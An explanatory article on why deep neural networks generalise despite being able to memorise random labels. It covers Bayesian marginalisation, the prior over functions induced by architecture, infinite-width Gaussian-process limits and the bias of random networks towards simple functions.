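# Bayesian marginalisation and the prior over functions as an explanation of why deep networks generalise

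## What is the puzzle of generalisation, and what would a Bayesian answer to it be?

Deep neural networks are the models behind most current image recognisers, translators and chatbots. A network takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes it through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as the label "cat". The adjustable numbers in those layers, often millions or more, are the network's weights, written collectively as w. In supervised learning, an algorithm changes the weights until the network's outputs match those in the training data D, which pairs each input with its correct output. The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch.

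Researchers fit a network to training data so that it will predict well on other data, which they call generalisation. To estimate how well it generalises, they hold back some labelled examples as a test set. The training error is the share of mistakes on the training data, the test error is the share on the test set, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them. One account of why the gap is often small comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats uncertainty about a hypothesis as a probability and updates that probability as data arrive. On this account, a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and a simple random distribution over its weights together make some input-output functions far more probable than others before training begins, and the probable ones tend to predict well.

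### Networks that can fit any labels

Older theory gives a reason to expect the opposite. A model with many more parameters than data points can fit accidents in the data and then predict badly, which statisticians call overfitting. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the formal version. The capacity of a class of functions measures how flexibly the class can fit any sample. Finite capacity is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that, on a large enough sample, every function in the class has a training error close to its true error. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and it is empty for networks of modern size. One could still hope that the networks SGD reaches form a much smaller class than the architecture allows.

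Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. The figures below come from runs without any regularisation (the usual devices for discouraging overfitting).

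| Network and data | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1,649,402 weights), CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three-layer plain network (1,735,178 weights), CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer plain network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
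| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Random labels bear no relation to the images, so a network trained on them can only guess on the test set, which gives an accuracy of about 10% on CIFAR-10. Yet the small Inception network, a design for image recognition, memorised all 50,000 random labels. Zhang and colleagues had not changed the architecture, the algorithm or its settings, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random noise.

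Most of the older explanations cannot account for a generalisation gap of 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other, because they rely on quantities that are the same in both. The number of weights does not change, nor does the capacity of the class. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is roughly how well a class can match random labels on average, and for these networks it must be close to its maximum. Uniform stability, which measures how much an algorithm's result depends on any single training example, ignores the labels. Counting weights also fails to explain differences between architectures. The plain network has slightly more weights than the small Inception and also fits its training data perfectly, but it gets barely half the test images right.

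Regularisation does not fully explain generalisation either. The small Inception reached 89.05% accuracy on the test set with random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% without them, so most of its performance did not depend on either. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

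None of this means that large networks generalise badly. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, and an informative account needs something more, such as the geometry of the data, a bias in the algorithm, or a prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) restates the puzzle by counting functions. If a network fits the training set perfectly, the only open question is how it labels the test set. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, there are 10^10,000 possible labellings, and nearly all of them are badly wrong, yet training finds one of the rare good ones. Whatever causes this is called the network's inductive bias, meaning a learner's tendency to favour some solutions that fit the data over others.

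### Bayes' rule for weights

A Bayesian treats each setting of the weights as a hypothesis and begins with a prior over weights, p(w), which is commonly a bell curve centred on zero for each weight separately. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw.

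The result, p(w|D), is the posterior: the prior reweighted by how well each setting fits. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, the probability that the model assigns to the data when its weights come at random from the prior. To predict the output y for a new input x, a Bayesian then computes

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw.

Marginalisation averages the predictions of all weight settings, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is called the Bayesian model average. Wilson (2019) points out in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that the formula for this average is uncontroversial, since it follows from the sum and product rules of probability. People disagree over whether the average is worth computing for a network, and which prior to use.

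Ordinary training instead searches for the one setting ŵ that maximises log p(D|w) + log p(w). For a classifier, −log p(D|w) is the usual cross-entropy loss. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², then −log p(w) is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², plus a constant, which is the penalty that weight decay adds. So training with weight decay approximates the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the setting with the highest posterior density. The trained network predicts with p(y|x,ŵ) alone, as if the whole posterior were concentrated at ŵ.

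Wilson therefore denies that MAP training is Bayesian in any serious sense, even though it uses a prior and Bayes' rule. For example, a completely flat prior doesn't change where the maximum lies, but it can greatly affect the average. A spike is a fair summary of the posterior if the data narrowly constrain the weights. With dozens of weights per training example, they usually don't, and many different settings fit the data but disagree about new inputs.

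### From weights to functions

What a user sees of a network is the function it computes, so the same reasoning needs a version for functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, supplied the central definition. The parameter-function map M sends each weight setting w to the function f that the network then computes. A prior over weights, pushed through this map, becomes a prior over functions:

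P(f) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] p(w) dw,

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. P(f) is simply the probability that random weights produce f. For a small enough problem one can estimate it by drawing weights many times, running the network on a fixed list of inputs and counting how often each pattern of labels comes up.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, use this definition with functions that are labellings of a finite set of inputs, and they assume that the training labels contain no noise. The likelihood is then 1 for a function that gets every training example right and 0 for any other. Bayes' rule shrinks to

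P(f|D) = P(f) / P(D) if f fits all of D, and 0 otherwise,

and P(D) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit.

In a toy example with two inputs, a and b, each labelled 0 or 1, there are four possible functions. Suppose random weights produce these functions with the unequal probabilities below, and the only training example is a, with label 0.

| Function | Label of a | Label of b | Prior P(f) | Posterior P(f\|D) |
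|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| f₄ | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The data eliminate f₂ and f₄. The remaining functions, f₁ and f₃, have a total prior probability of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, which is the marginal likelihood. Dividing each function's prior probability by 0.60 gives a posterior of 0.75 for f₁ and 0.25 for f₃, so f₁ is still three times as probable as f₃. Someone who keeps drawing random weights until a draw gives the right output for input a will end up with f₁ three times in four. This procedure, guess and check, produces one draw from the posterior.

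The model average gives b the label 0 with probability 0.75. If all four functions had started at 0.25, that probability would have been 0.5. A learner with this uniform prior fits its training data perfectly but can do no better than chance on other inputs, so the generalisation here comes entirely from the unequal prior.

Fitting random labels now looks less paradoxical. All four functions have some prior probability, so the learner can fit any labels for a and b, including the unlikely pair 1 and 0. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, separate two properties that the capacity measures do not distinguish. A model's support is the range of datasets to which it gives non-zero probability, and its inductive bias is the way it spreads probability over that range. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that deep networks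 have very wide support, but not how they spread probability over it. Gaussian processes, a much older kind of model, can also fit random labels. Researchers still disagree about how deep the puzzle is. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished their paper with "(Still)" added to the title, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, answered that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation.

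However, Bayes' rule carries a bias from the prior into the predictions without giving any reason to think the bias suits the task. In the toy case, if the true function is f₃, the same prior leads to the wrong label for b. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to accounts based on a bias towards simple functions. The classical bound on the generalisation gap holds for any task, whereas the newer accounts depend on the assumption that functions with high prior probability suit the problems people set. A full explanation requires justifying that assumption as well as measuring the prior.

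### Two claims that are easy to confuse

In this literature, "Bayesian" refers to two different claims. The explanatory claim is that networks generalise because of the prior over functions, even when an engineer trains a single network by SGD and does no averaging. The prescriptive claim is that a good predictor should average over hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, rather than rely on one.

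A person can accept the explanatory claim and see little use in averaging. If the posterior in the toy case were 0.99 for f₁ and 0.01 for f₃, with f₁ the truth, guess and check would produce the right network 99 times in 100. Averaging over many networks would take many times the compute and improve on this very little. At 0.75 and 0.25 averaging helps more, because one draw in four is wrong about b, while the average always favours the right answer. A person can also consistently accept only the prescriptive claim. They might believe that SGD's path through weight space is what leads to good functions, and still average over several networks because the data leave several good answers open.

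The two claims also call for different evidence. SGD is not guess and check, so the explanatory claim depends on whether SGD finds particular functions with roughly their posterior probabilities. This is the main question Mingard and colleagues study. Testing the prescriptive claim requires comparing the average's predictions with a single network's, for both accuracy and calibration (whether a predictor that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time). A poor result for averaging would not by itself refute the explanatory claim.

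The prescriptive claim is the older of the two. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier's output should come from marginalising over the posterior, and found that even a simple approximation to the integral improved performance. Neal (1994), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, turned to the prior. Neal wrote that a distribution over weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that what matters is the distribution over functions it implies. With a suitable prior, that distribution approaches a sensible limit as the number of units grows without bound, so there is no need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, combined this analysis with a practical method of sampling from the posterior. The statistician Leo Breiman, quoted by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, had already raised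 the puzzle in 1995, asking why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit. Interest revived after the random-label experiment. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that the bias of the parameter-function map is the fundamental reason why deep networks generalise. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* grew out of Wilson's replies to what Wilson saw as misunderstandings of the field. In 2020 Wilson and Izmailov combined an account of the prior over functions with a case for averaging, and described their aims as "largely prescriptive".

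## Why does the prior over functions matter, and not the prior over weights?

Engineers usually give each weight an independent normal distribution centred on zero for convenience, not because they have a belief about any particular weight. Critics of Bayesian neural networks object that such a prior is meaningless. Wilson and Izmailov, like Neal, agree when the weights are considered alone. But the prior over functions, P(f), controls generalisation, and it depends on the architecture as well as the prior over weights.

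Wilson makes the point with vague priors, which express almost no preference. A vague prior placed directly on functions amounts to white noise, in which the value at one input carries no information about the value at any other, so training data would not help with predictions at new inputs. But a vague prior on the weights of a convolutional network produces structured functions, because the architecture is itself highly structured and applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

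### Two ways to write a straight line

The two priors can differ even in a very small network. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear networks, the simplest of which has one input and one hidden unit and computes f(x) = w₁w₂x. This network and the model f(x) = bx can both express every straight line through the origin and nothing else. If every weight, including b, has a standard normal prior, the slope has mean zero and variance one in both models, but its distribution differs between them.

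| | f(x) = bx | f(x) = w₁w₂x |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the slope lies within 0.1 of zero | 8% | 22% |
| Chance that the slope lies beyond 3 in either direction | 0.3% | 2% |
| Smallest MAP penalty for slope b | b²/2 | \|b\| |
| MAP slope after observing y = 0.8 at x = 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| MAP slope after observing y = 3 at x = 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A product is close to zero whenever either factor is, so the two-weight model produces many nearly flat lines. It also produces more steep ones, because two moderately large factors multiply to a large slope. (The exact density of the slope is K₀(|b|)/π, where K₀ is a Bessel function that grows without limit as b approaches zero.)

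The weight-decay penalty for the one-weight model bx is b²/2. For the two-weight model it is (w₁² + w₂²)/2, and many pairs of weights give the same slope b = w₁w₂. The smallest penalty for a given slope is |b|, reached when |w₁| = |w₂| = √|b|, because (w₁² + w₂²)/2 is never smaller than |w₁w₂|. If the observation has Gaussian noise of variance one, MAP training minimises (y − b)²/2 plus the penalty. The quadratic penalty halves the observed slope. The absolute-value penalty reduces its size by 1, stopping at zero, so small slopes become zero and large ones shrink by a smaller proportion.

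Even the absolute-value penalty does not describe the prior over functions. A slope density proportional to e^(−|b|) would put 9.5% of the probability within 0.1 of zero, but the actual prior puts 22% there. The penalty reflects only the most probable pair of weights for each slope, whereas the probability of a range of slopes includes every pair that produces a slope in that range. MAP training and posterior averaging can therefore give different slopes. Given the observation of 0.8, the MAP slope is exactly zero, but the posterior average is positive because positive slopes fit better than negative ones, which are equally probable under the prior.

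Kobialka and colleagues then widen the network to M hidden units, so the slope is a sum of M products. Suppose the data fix the slope at β. In a wide network, each weight still has mean zero and nearly its prior variance, and the covariance between the two weights of a unit is only β/M, or 0.001 for a thousand units and a slope of 1. The data therefore determine the function completely while hardly changing the distribution of any individual weight.

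Conversely, very different priors over weights can imply the same prior over functions. Wilson and Izmailov prove this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network has no biases (constants added at each unit), the product of the layers' weight standard deviations sets the scale of the output. In a two-layer network, standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 therefore give the same P(f) as 1 and 1.

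### Flatness and the choice of coordinates

This freedom is a problem for explanations of generalisation based directly on the weights. One popular explanation is that good solutions lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. Dinh and colleagues (2017) objected that reparametrising a network, which rewrites its weights, can change the flatness without changing the function. In the two-weight model, suppose the best-fitting slope is 1 and the error is (1 − w₁w₂)²/2. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly and compute the same function, but the curvature of the error in its steepest direction, w₁² + w₂², is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

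Wilson and Izmailov accept the objection but think it does not apply to the kind of flatness that matters in practice. The flat regions that are associated with good generalisation contain many different functions, which all perform well and each contribute to a Bayesian average. In a flat region made by rescaling, the different weights all give the same function.

Wilson also argues that averaging does not depend on the parametrisation at all, which is too strong a claim. The argument is that under a truly vague prior, each weight setting counts according to its likelihood, which depends only on the function, so the averaging takes place over functions. But a density that is flat in w₁ and w₂ is not flat in the slope b, so a person who adopts new coordinates and puts a vague prior on them will usually get a different P(f). The average stays the same only if each set of functions keeps its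 prior probability when the coordinates change.

### Wide support and a well-placed bias

Wilson and Izmailov want P(f) to have the widest possible support and an inductive bias that favours the kind of problem at hand. Their opening example is a graph of monthly airline passenger numbers, to which one could fit a straight line, a cubic, or a polynomial with about 10⁴ coefficients. Most audiences choose the line or the cubic for fear of overfitting. Wilson and Izmailov choose the large polynomial because it includes the other two as special cases, and some setting of its coefficients surely describes the process better than either. They add that beliefs about how complicated a process is should not usually depend on how many data points one has.

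A high-degree polynomial is only a sensible choice with a suitable prior on its coefficients. Suppose that time runs from 0 to 1, that the polynomial has degree 10,000, and that the coefficients have independent normal priors with mean zero. If all the variances are equal, the terms above the cubic supply 99.96% of the prior variance at time 1, and typical curves swing sharply near time 1. If the standard deviation halves from each coefficient to the next, the same terms supply 0.4%, and a typical curve is close to a cubic. Both models have 10,001 coefficients and are equally flexible, since they can represent exactly the same curves, but only the first tends to produce complicated functions.

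A model with wide support has less probability to assign to each dataset on average, because its probabilities over all possible datasets must sum to one. A straight-line model concentrates its probability on a few datasets. If the truth is curved, more data will only increase the probability it gives to a wrong answer. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly can represent the truth but needs many examples to learn it. In a sketch not backed by measurements, Wilson and Izmailov suggest that a very large fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before) has this problem with images. They suggest that a convolutional network has similarly wide support but puts more of its probability on image-like problems.

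Gaussian processes combine wide support and a strong bias in a form that is easier to analyse. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x,x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The common RBF, or Gaussian, kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), so functions tend to take similar values at nearby inputs, and the length-scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With this kernel, every possible set of observations has positive density, but the probable functions are smooth and slowly varying.

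### What a random network becomes when it is infinitely wide

Neal showed in 1994 that the prior over functions of a one-hidden-layer network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended this to networks of any depth. For these very wide networks, one can write down the prior over functions, P(f), exactly.

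The derivation goes layer by layer. A unit in layer l adds up a bias and N terms, each of which is a random weight times the output of a unit below. Let the biases have variance σ_b² and the weights variance σ_w²/N, so that the sum stays finite as N grows. The terms are independent and identically distributed, and by the central limit theorem their sum becomes Gaussian. The same holds jointly for the sums at any finite set of inputs, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero, and its kernel follows from the kernel one layer down:

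Kₗ(x,x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)],

where φ is the non-linearity (ReLU, for example) and u and u′ are Gaussian variables with the variances and covariance that Kₗ₋₁ gives for x and x′. The recursion starts from the inputs themselves, with K₀(x,x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d for inputs of d numbers. The Gaussian process at the end is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP).

For ReLU networks the expectation has a closed form. With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the variance stays the same from layer to layer, and only the correlation changes. If the correlation between two inputs is cos θ at one layer, then at the next it is

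[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

Two orthogonal inputs have a correlation of zero and an angle of θ = π/2. After one layer their correlation is 1/π, or 0.32. The corresponding angle is about 1.25 radians, for which the formula gives a correlation of 0.49 after two layers. A third layer raises it to 0.60.

These numbers turn directly into predictions. With training targets t and noise variance σ_ε², the exact posterior mean at a new input x* is

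K(x*,D) [K(D,D) + σ_ε² I]⁻¹ t,

where K(D,D) holds the kernel values between training inputs, K(x*,D) holds those between x* and the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the only training example is one of two orthogonal inputs of equal length, with target 1 and no noise. The formula then predicts 0.32 at the other input for a network with one hidden layer and 0.49 with two. Linear algebra has replaced an integral over infinitely many weights.

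The recursion also shows that a bell curve over weights does not guarantee a useful P(f). Lee and colleagues point out that in ReLU networks the correlation between every pair of inputs approaches 1 as layers are added, so an extremely deep random network barely distinguishes between inputs. With the tanh non-linearity, which maps values to between −1 and 1, the outcome depends on the variances of the weights and biases. Dissimilar inputs become more alike if the biases dominate, and similar inputs become less alike if the weights dominate. In their experiments, deep NNGPs did best near the boundary between these regimes, and accuracy fell towards chance far from it.

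With well-chosen variances, the infinite network predicts well. On CIFAR-10, with 45,000 training images and ReLU units, the best NNGP classified 55.7% of test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best fully connected network trained by a variant of SGD. With 1,000 training images, the accuracies were 36% and 32%. Lee and colleagues also found that the finite networks came closer to the NNGP as they got wider. Convolutional and attention networks also have Gaussian process limits, according to the review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021).

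### What the limit loses

In a finite network, training changes the hidden layers, which changes which inputs the network treats as similar. Researchers call this feature learning, or representation learning. It does not happen in the infinite limit. The kernel at each layer is an average over the hidden units, and as their number grows, the random variation in that average shrinks to zero. The kernel is then the same for every draw of the weights, so the training labels cannot change it. They affect the predictions only through the vector t in the formula above.

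Wilson and Izmailov therefore warn against using the limit as a drop-in replacement for a network. They compare training a network to learning a kernel, and note that MacKay raised the same concern in 1998. They are also cautious about designing priors directly over functions if the result merely imitates a familiar Gaussian process. Lee and colleagues, however, saw no clear advantage from learned features in their fully connected networks. Some constructions keep part of the limit's convenience but still let the network learn features. One makes only some layers infinitely wide. Another, the deep kernel machine, changes how the limit is taken, and is used in *Flexible Infinite-Width Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024).

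Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, approach the problem through large deviations, the mathematics of very rare events. A random network of width n almost always has a kernel close to that of the NNGP. The chance of some other kernel κ shrinks roughly as e^(−n I(κ)), where I(κ) measures how unusual κ is and equals zero for the NNGP kernel. Normally such rare kernels drop out as n grows. But if the data also count n times as heavily, a rare kernel that fits them better can win. The most probable outputs h then minimise

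½ Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ½‖h‖²_κ + I(κ)

over both h and κ. The first term is the error on the training data, and the second measures how improbable h is under a Gaussian process with kernel κ. An ordinary NNGP has only these two terms, with κ fixed in advance. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the best κ differs from the NNGP kernel whenever the training targets are not all zero. The labels now help to choose the kernel, which is a form of feature learning.

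The theory was tested on networks with one hidden layer that learned a step function from six points. Its predictions agreed with the NNGP's in some regions near the data but diverged further away, where the chosen kernel also differed more from the NNGP's. The result depends on giving the data more weight than Bayes' rule does. A six-point problem also doesn't show how much this mechanism contributes in an image classifier.

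### Evidence from untrained networks

If architecture turns a vague prior over weights into a useful prior over functions, networks with random weights should already show some of the benefit. Wilson and Izmailov cite two earlier results. In one, Ulyanov and colleagues (2018) used a randomly initialised convolutional network, with no training on other images, to remove noise from pictures, sharpen them and fill in missing parts. This method, called the deep image prior, fits the network's weights to the damaged picture, so the fitting procedure may explain part of its success.

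The other result comes from Zhang and colleagues, in the same paper as the random-label experiment. They classified CIFAR-10 images with a Gaussian kernel applied to the raw pixels, which gave a test error of 46%. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, the error fell to 17%, and a penalty on large weights lowered it to 15%. Wilson and Izmailov report the improvement as a rise in accuracy from 54% to 71%, but the original errors correspond to a rise from 54% to 83%, which strengthens their case. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) likewise found that classifiers built on random Gaussian filters did not perform much worse than those built on learned filters.

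Wilson and Izmailov also measured a prior directly by drawing 100 random settings of the weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and running each on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, 200 from each of five classes. For every pair of images, they computed the correlation across draws between the network's raw scores for one class. Pairs of the same digit had higher correlations than pairs of different digits. This held for weight standard deviations of 0.02, 0.1 and 1, although the correlations weakened slightly as the standard deviation grew.

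Two pictures of the same digit share many pixels, so a much simpler model might show the same pattern. Wilson and Izmailov compared a random PreResNet-20, a deeper convolutional network, with a linear model and an RBF kernel. They damaged 100 CIFAR-10 images in 17 ways at five levels of severity, and measured how strongly each model's scores for a damaged image correlated with its scores for the original. They set the RBF kernel's length-scale to match the network's average correlation between undamaged images. As severity increased, the network's correlations fell more slowly than the other models' for every kind of damage except snow, fog, and changes in brightness or saturation. Even before training, then, the network gives a blurred or noisy picture scores similar to the original's, which is useful for recognising objects.

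The scale of the weight prior mattered less. Wilson and Izmailov varied the prior's standard deviation and approximated the posterior for PreResNet-20 and another convolutional network. Very small standard deviations hurt performance because they constrained the weights too tightly. Above the best range, performance remained reasonable and changed little. None of this establishes that random networks tend to produce simple functions in general, which other researchers have measured separately.

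### Gaussian processes and the random-label puzzle

Wilson and Izmailov use the same ideas to explain the random-label experiment. If networks can memorise noise and still generalise on real data because they have wide support and a sensible bias, a Gaussian process should do the same. They tested one with an RBF kernel on CIFAR-10. With random labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy, about chance. With the true labels, it reached 72.8% training accuracy and 54.3% test accuracy. The approximate marginal likelihood, which they computed for two of the classes, fell as they randomised more of the labels, so the model could represent the noise but assigned it low probability.

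The experiment shows that neural networks are not the only models that behave this way. The match is looser than the exact one Wilson and Izmailov describe, because Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted the true labels perfectly, while the Gaussian process got more than a quarter of them wrong. This may be partly because Wilson and Izmailov saved computation by training ten separate classifiers, one per class, each on the 5,000 images of its own class and only 10,000 of the rest. They then assigned each image to the most confident classifier.

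A larger gap remains in test accuracy. The Gaussian process reaches 54.3%, which matches a fully connected network but is more than 30 points below the small Inception, a convolutional network. Wide support and a bias towards smooth functions are evidently not enough to explain why the better networks do so well. The CIFAR-10 results give some idea of where the difference comes from.

| Method | Features | Test accuracy | Source |
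|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel on pixels | fixed | 54% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gaussian process with RBF kernel on pixels | fixed | 54.3% | Wilson and Izmailov |
| NNGP of a fully connected network | fixed | 55.7% | Lee and colleagues |
| Fully connected network | learned | 53.1% | Lee and colleagues |
| Gaussian kernel on random convolutional features | fixed | 83% | Zhang and colleagues |
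| Small Inception, no regularisation | learned | 85.75% | Zhang and colleagues |

Convolution adds nearly 30 points even when its filters are random, while learning the features makes only a few points' difference in either direction. This favours the view that the architecture, through P(f), accounts for most of the generalisation. The evidence is rough because the experiments used different amounts of training data, different preprocessing and networks of different sizes. A cleaner test would compare a convolutional network with its infinite-width limit, which has the same architecture and lacks only the learned features.

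## Which functions do random networks favour?

Convolution builds knowledge about images into P(f), but plain fully connected networks also generalise, and not only on images. To explain this, Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed a more general bias, in which random weights produce functions with short descriptions far more often than functions with long ones. Testing this idea requires a way to measure the length of a function's description.

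### Measuring simplicity

Most of the evidence comes from small networks that compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits can represent any function by listing its outputs for the inputs 0000000, 0000001 and so on up to 1111111. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. The function that copies its last input has the string 010101..., which a very short program can print. A string of 128 coin tosses usually has no program much shorter than the string, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand 128-bit strings can have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. The value of K depends on the programming language, but switching from one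 language to another changes it by at most the same fixed amount for every string.

No algorithm can compute K for every string, so researchers approximate it using compression. Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a measure based on Lempel and Ziv's 1976 algorithm. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The string 010101... splits into three words: 0, 1, and the remainder, which repeats what came earlier. The Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity of a string of length n is log₂ n times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. For 128 bits the logarithm is 7, so 010101... has a complexity of 21. The two constant strings have a complexity of 7 by definition.

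This measure misses some regularities. A short program can print the digits of π, for example, but a compressor detects no pattern in them. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained similar results with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function and how often the function's output changes when one input bit changes.

### From random programs to random weights

The reason to expect a simplicity bias comes from algorithmic information theory, the study of programs and their lengths. Suppose that someone writes a program by tossing coins. A particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l), so the probability P(x) that a random program prints x is at least 2^(−K(x)). *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) compares this to monkeys typing into a computer, where the shortest program for an output is the one they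 are most likely to hit on. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the longer programs for x add at most a constant factor. The result is the coding theorem:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c),

where c is the same for every x.

The theorem applies to a universal computer, which can run any program. A neural network only performs a fixed series of calculations with its weights. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that covers such cases. Take any computable map from a finite set of inputs to outputs, apply it to every input, and tabulate the probability P(x) of each output. A standard code then gives x a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, which is 11 bits for an output with probability 1/1,024. Anyone who has the map can rebuild the table and decode the codeword, so the codeword describes x. The shortest description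 cannot be longer than this, apart from a constant, and therefore

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|map)+c),

where K(x|map) is the length of the shortest program for x when the map is already available.

For a network, the inputs to the map are weight settings, rounded to finitely many values, and the outputs are functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this map is simple, because it reads in the weights, puts them into the architecture, and evaluates the network at every input point. Knowing the map therefore saves few bits when describing a typical function, so K(f|map) is close to K(f).

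The last step is an assumption. Dingle and colleagues replace K with a measure that one can compute, such as LZ complexity, and absorb the unknown constants into two numbers, a and b. They call the result an ansatz, meaning an assumed form that needs testing. For networks it becomes the simplicity-bias bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where K(f) now stands for the approximate complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. Dingle and colleagues found that a bound of this form worked well for RNA folding, a model of the body's daily rhythm and a model of financial trading. It failed for a map built from a random matrix, which takes many bits to describe.

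The bound is an upper limit, so even a uniform prior, with P(f) = 2^(−128) for every function, can satisfy it. The argument therefore restricts the form a bias can take but does not prove that networks are biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge.

### What random weights produce

Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore measured the bias. They drew up to 10^10 random settings of the weights for a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas repeats would almost certainly not occur if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. All the frequent functions had low LZ complexity. The function at rank r had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), so the most common one made up about 1% of the draws. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect.

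If the same curve continues through all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, of which ten billion draws can only confirm the first ten. For a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues used the matching Gaussian process to estimate the probabilities of a convolutional network's random labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Again, simpler labellings were more probable.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved part of the claim in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. They calculated how many bits one has to flip in a string of n bits before the output of a very wide, random ReLU network that classifies such strings changes. The table compares their results for n = 1,000 with those for a function chosen uniformly at random.

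| | Random wide network | Uniformly random function |
|---|---|---|
| Flips to the nearest input with a different label | at least √(n/(2π ln n)), about 5 | 1 |
| Flips needed when the bits are chosen at random | about n/3, or 330 | 2 |

They proved that the second number grows in proportion to n, but the factor of one third comes from simulations. A rough argument explains the proportionality. Flipping one bit changes the network's score by a random amount, whose variance is at most about 4/n of the score's variance. If successive changes are independent, the total change becomes as large as a typical score after about n/4 flips.

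De Palma and colleagues regard this as settling the conjecture that random networks are biased towards simple functions, but it does not establish the exponential bound. Some simple functions are also sensitive to bit flips. The parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of ones in its input is odd, has a very short program, yet flipping any bit changes its output. De Palma and colleagues infer that random networks produce it with a probability that shrinks exponentially with n. Random networks therefore favour simple functions that are insensitive to bit flips.

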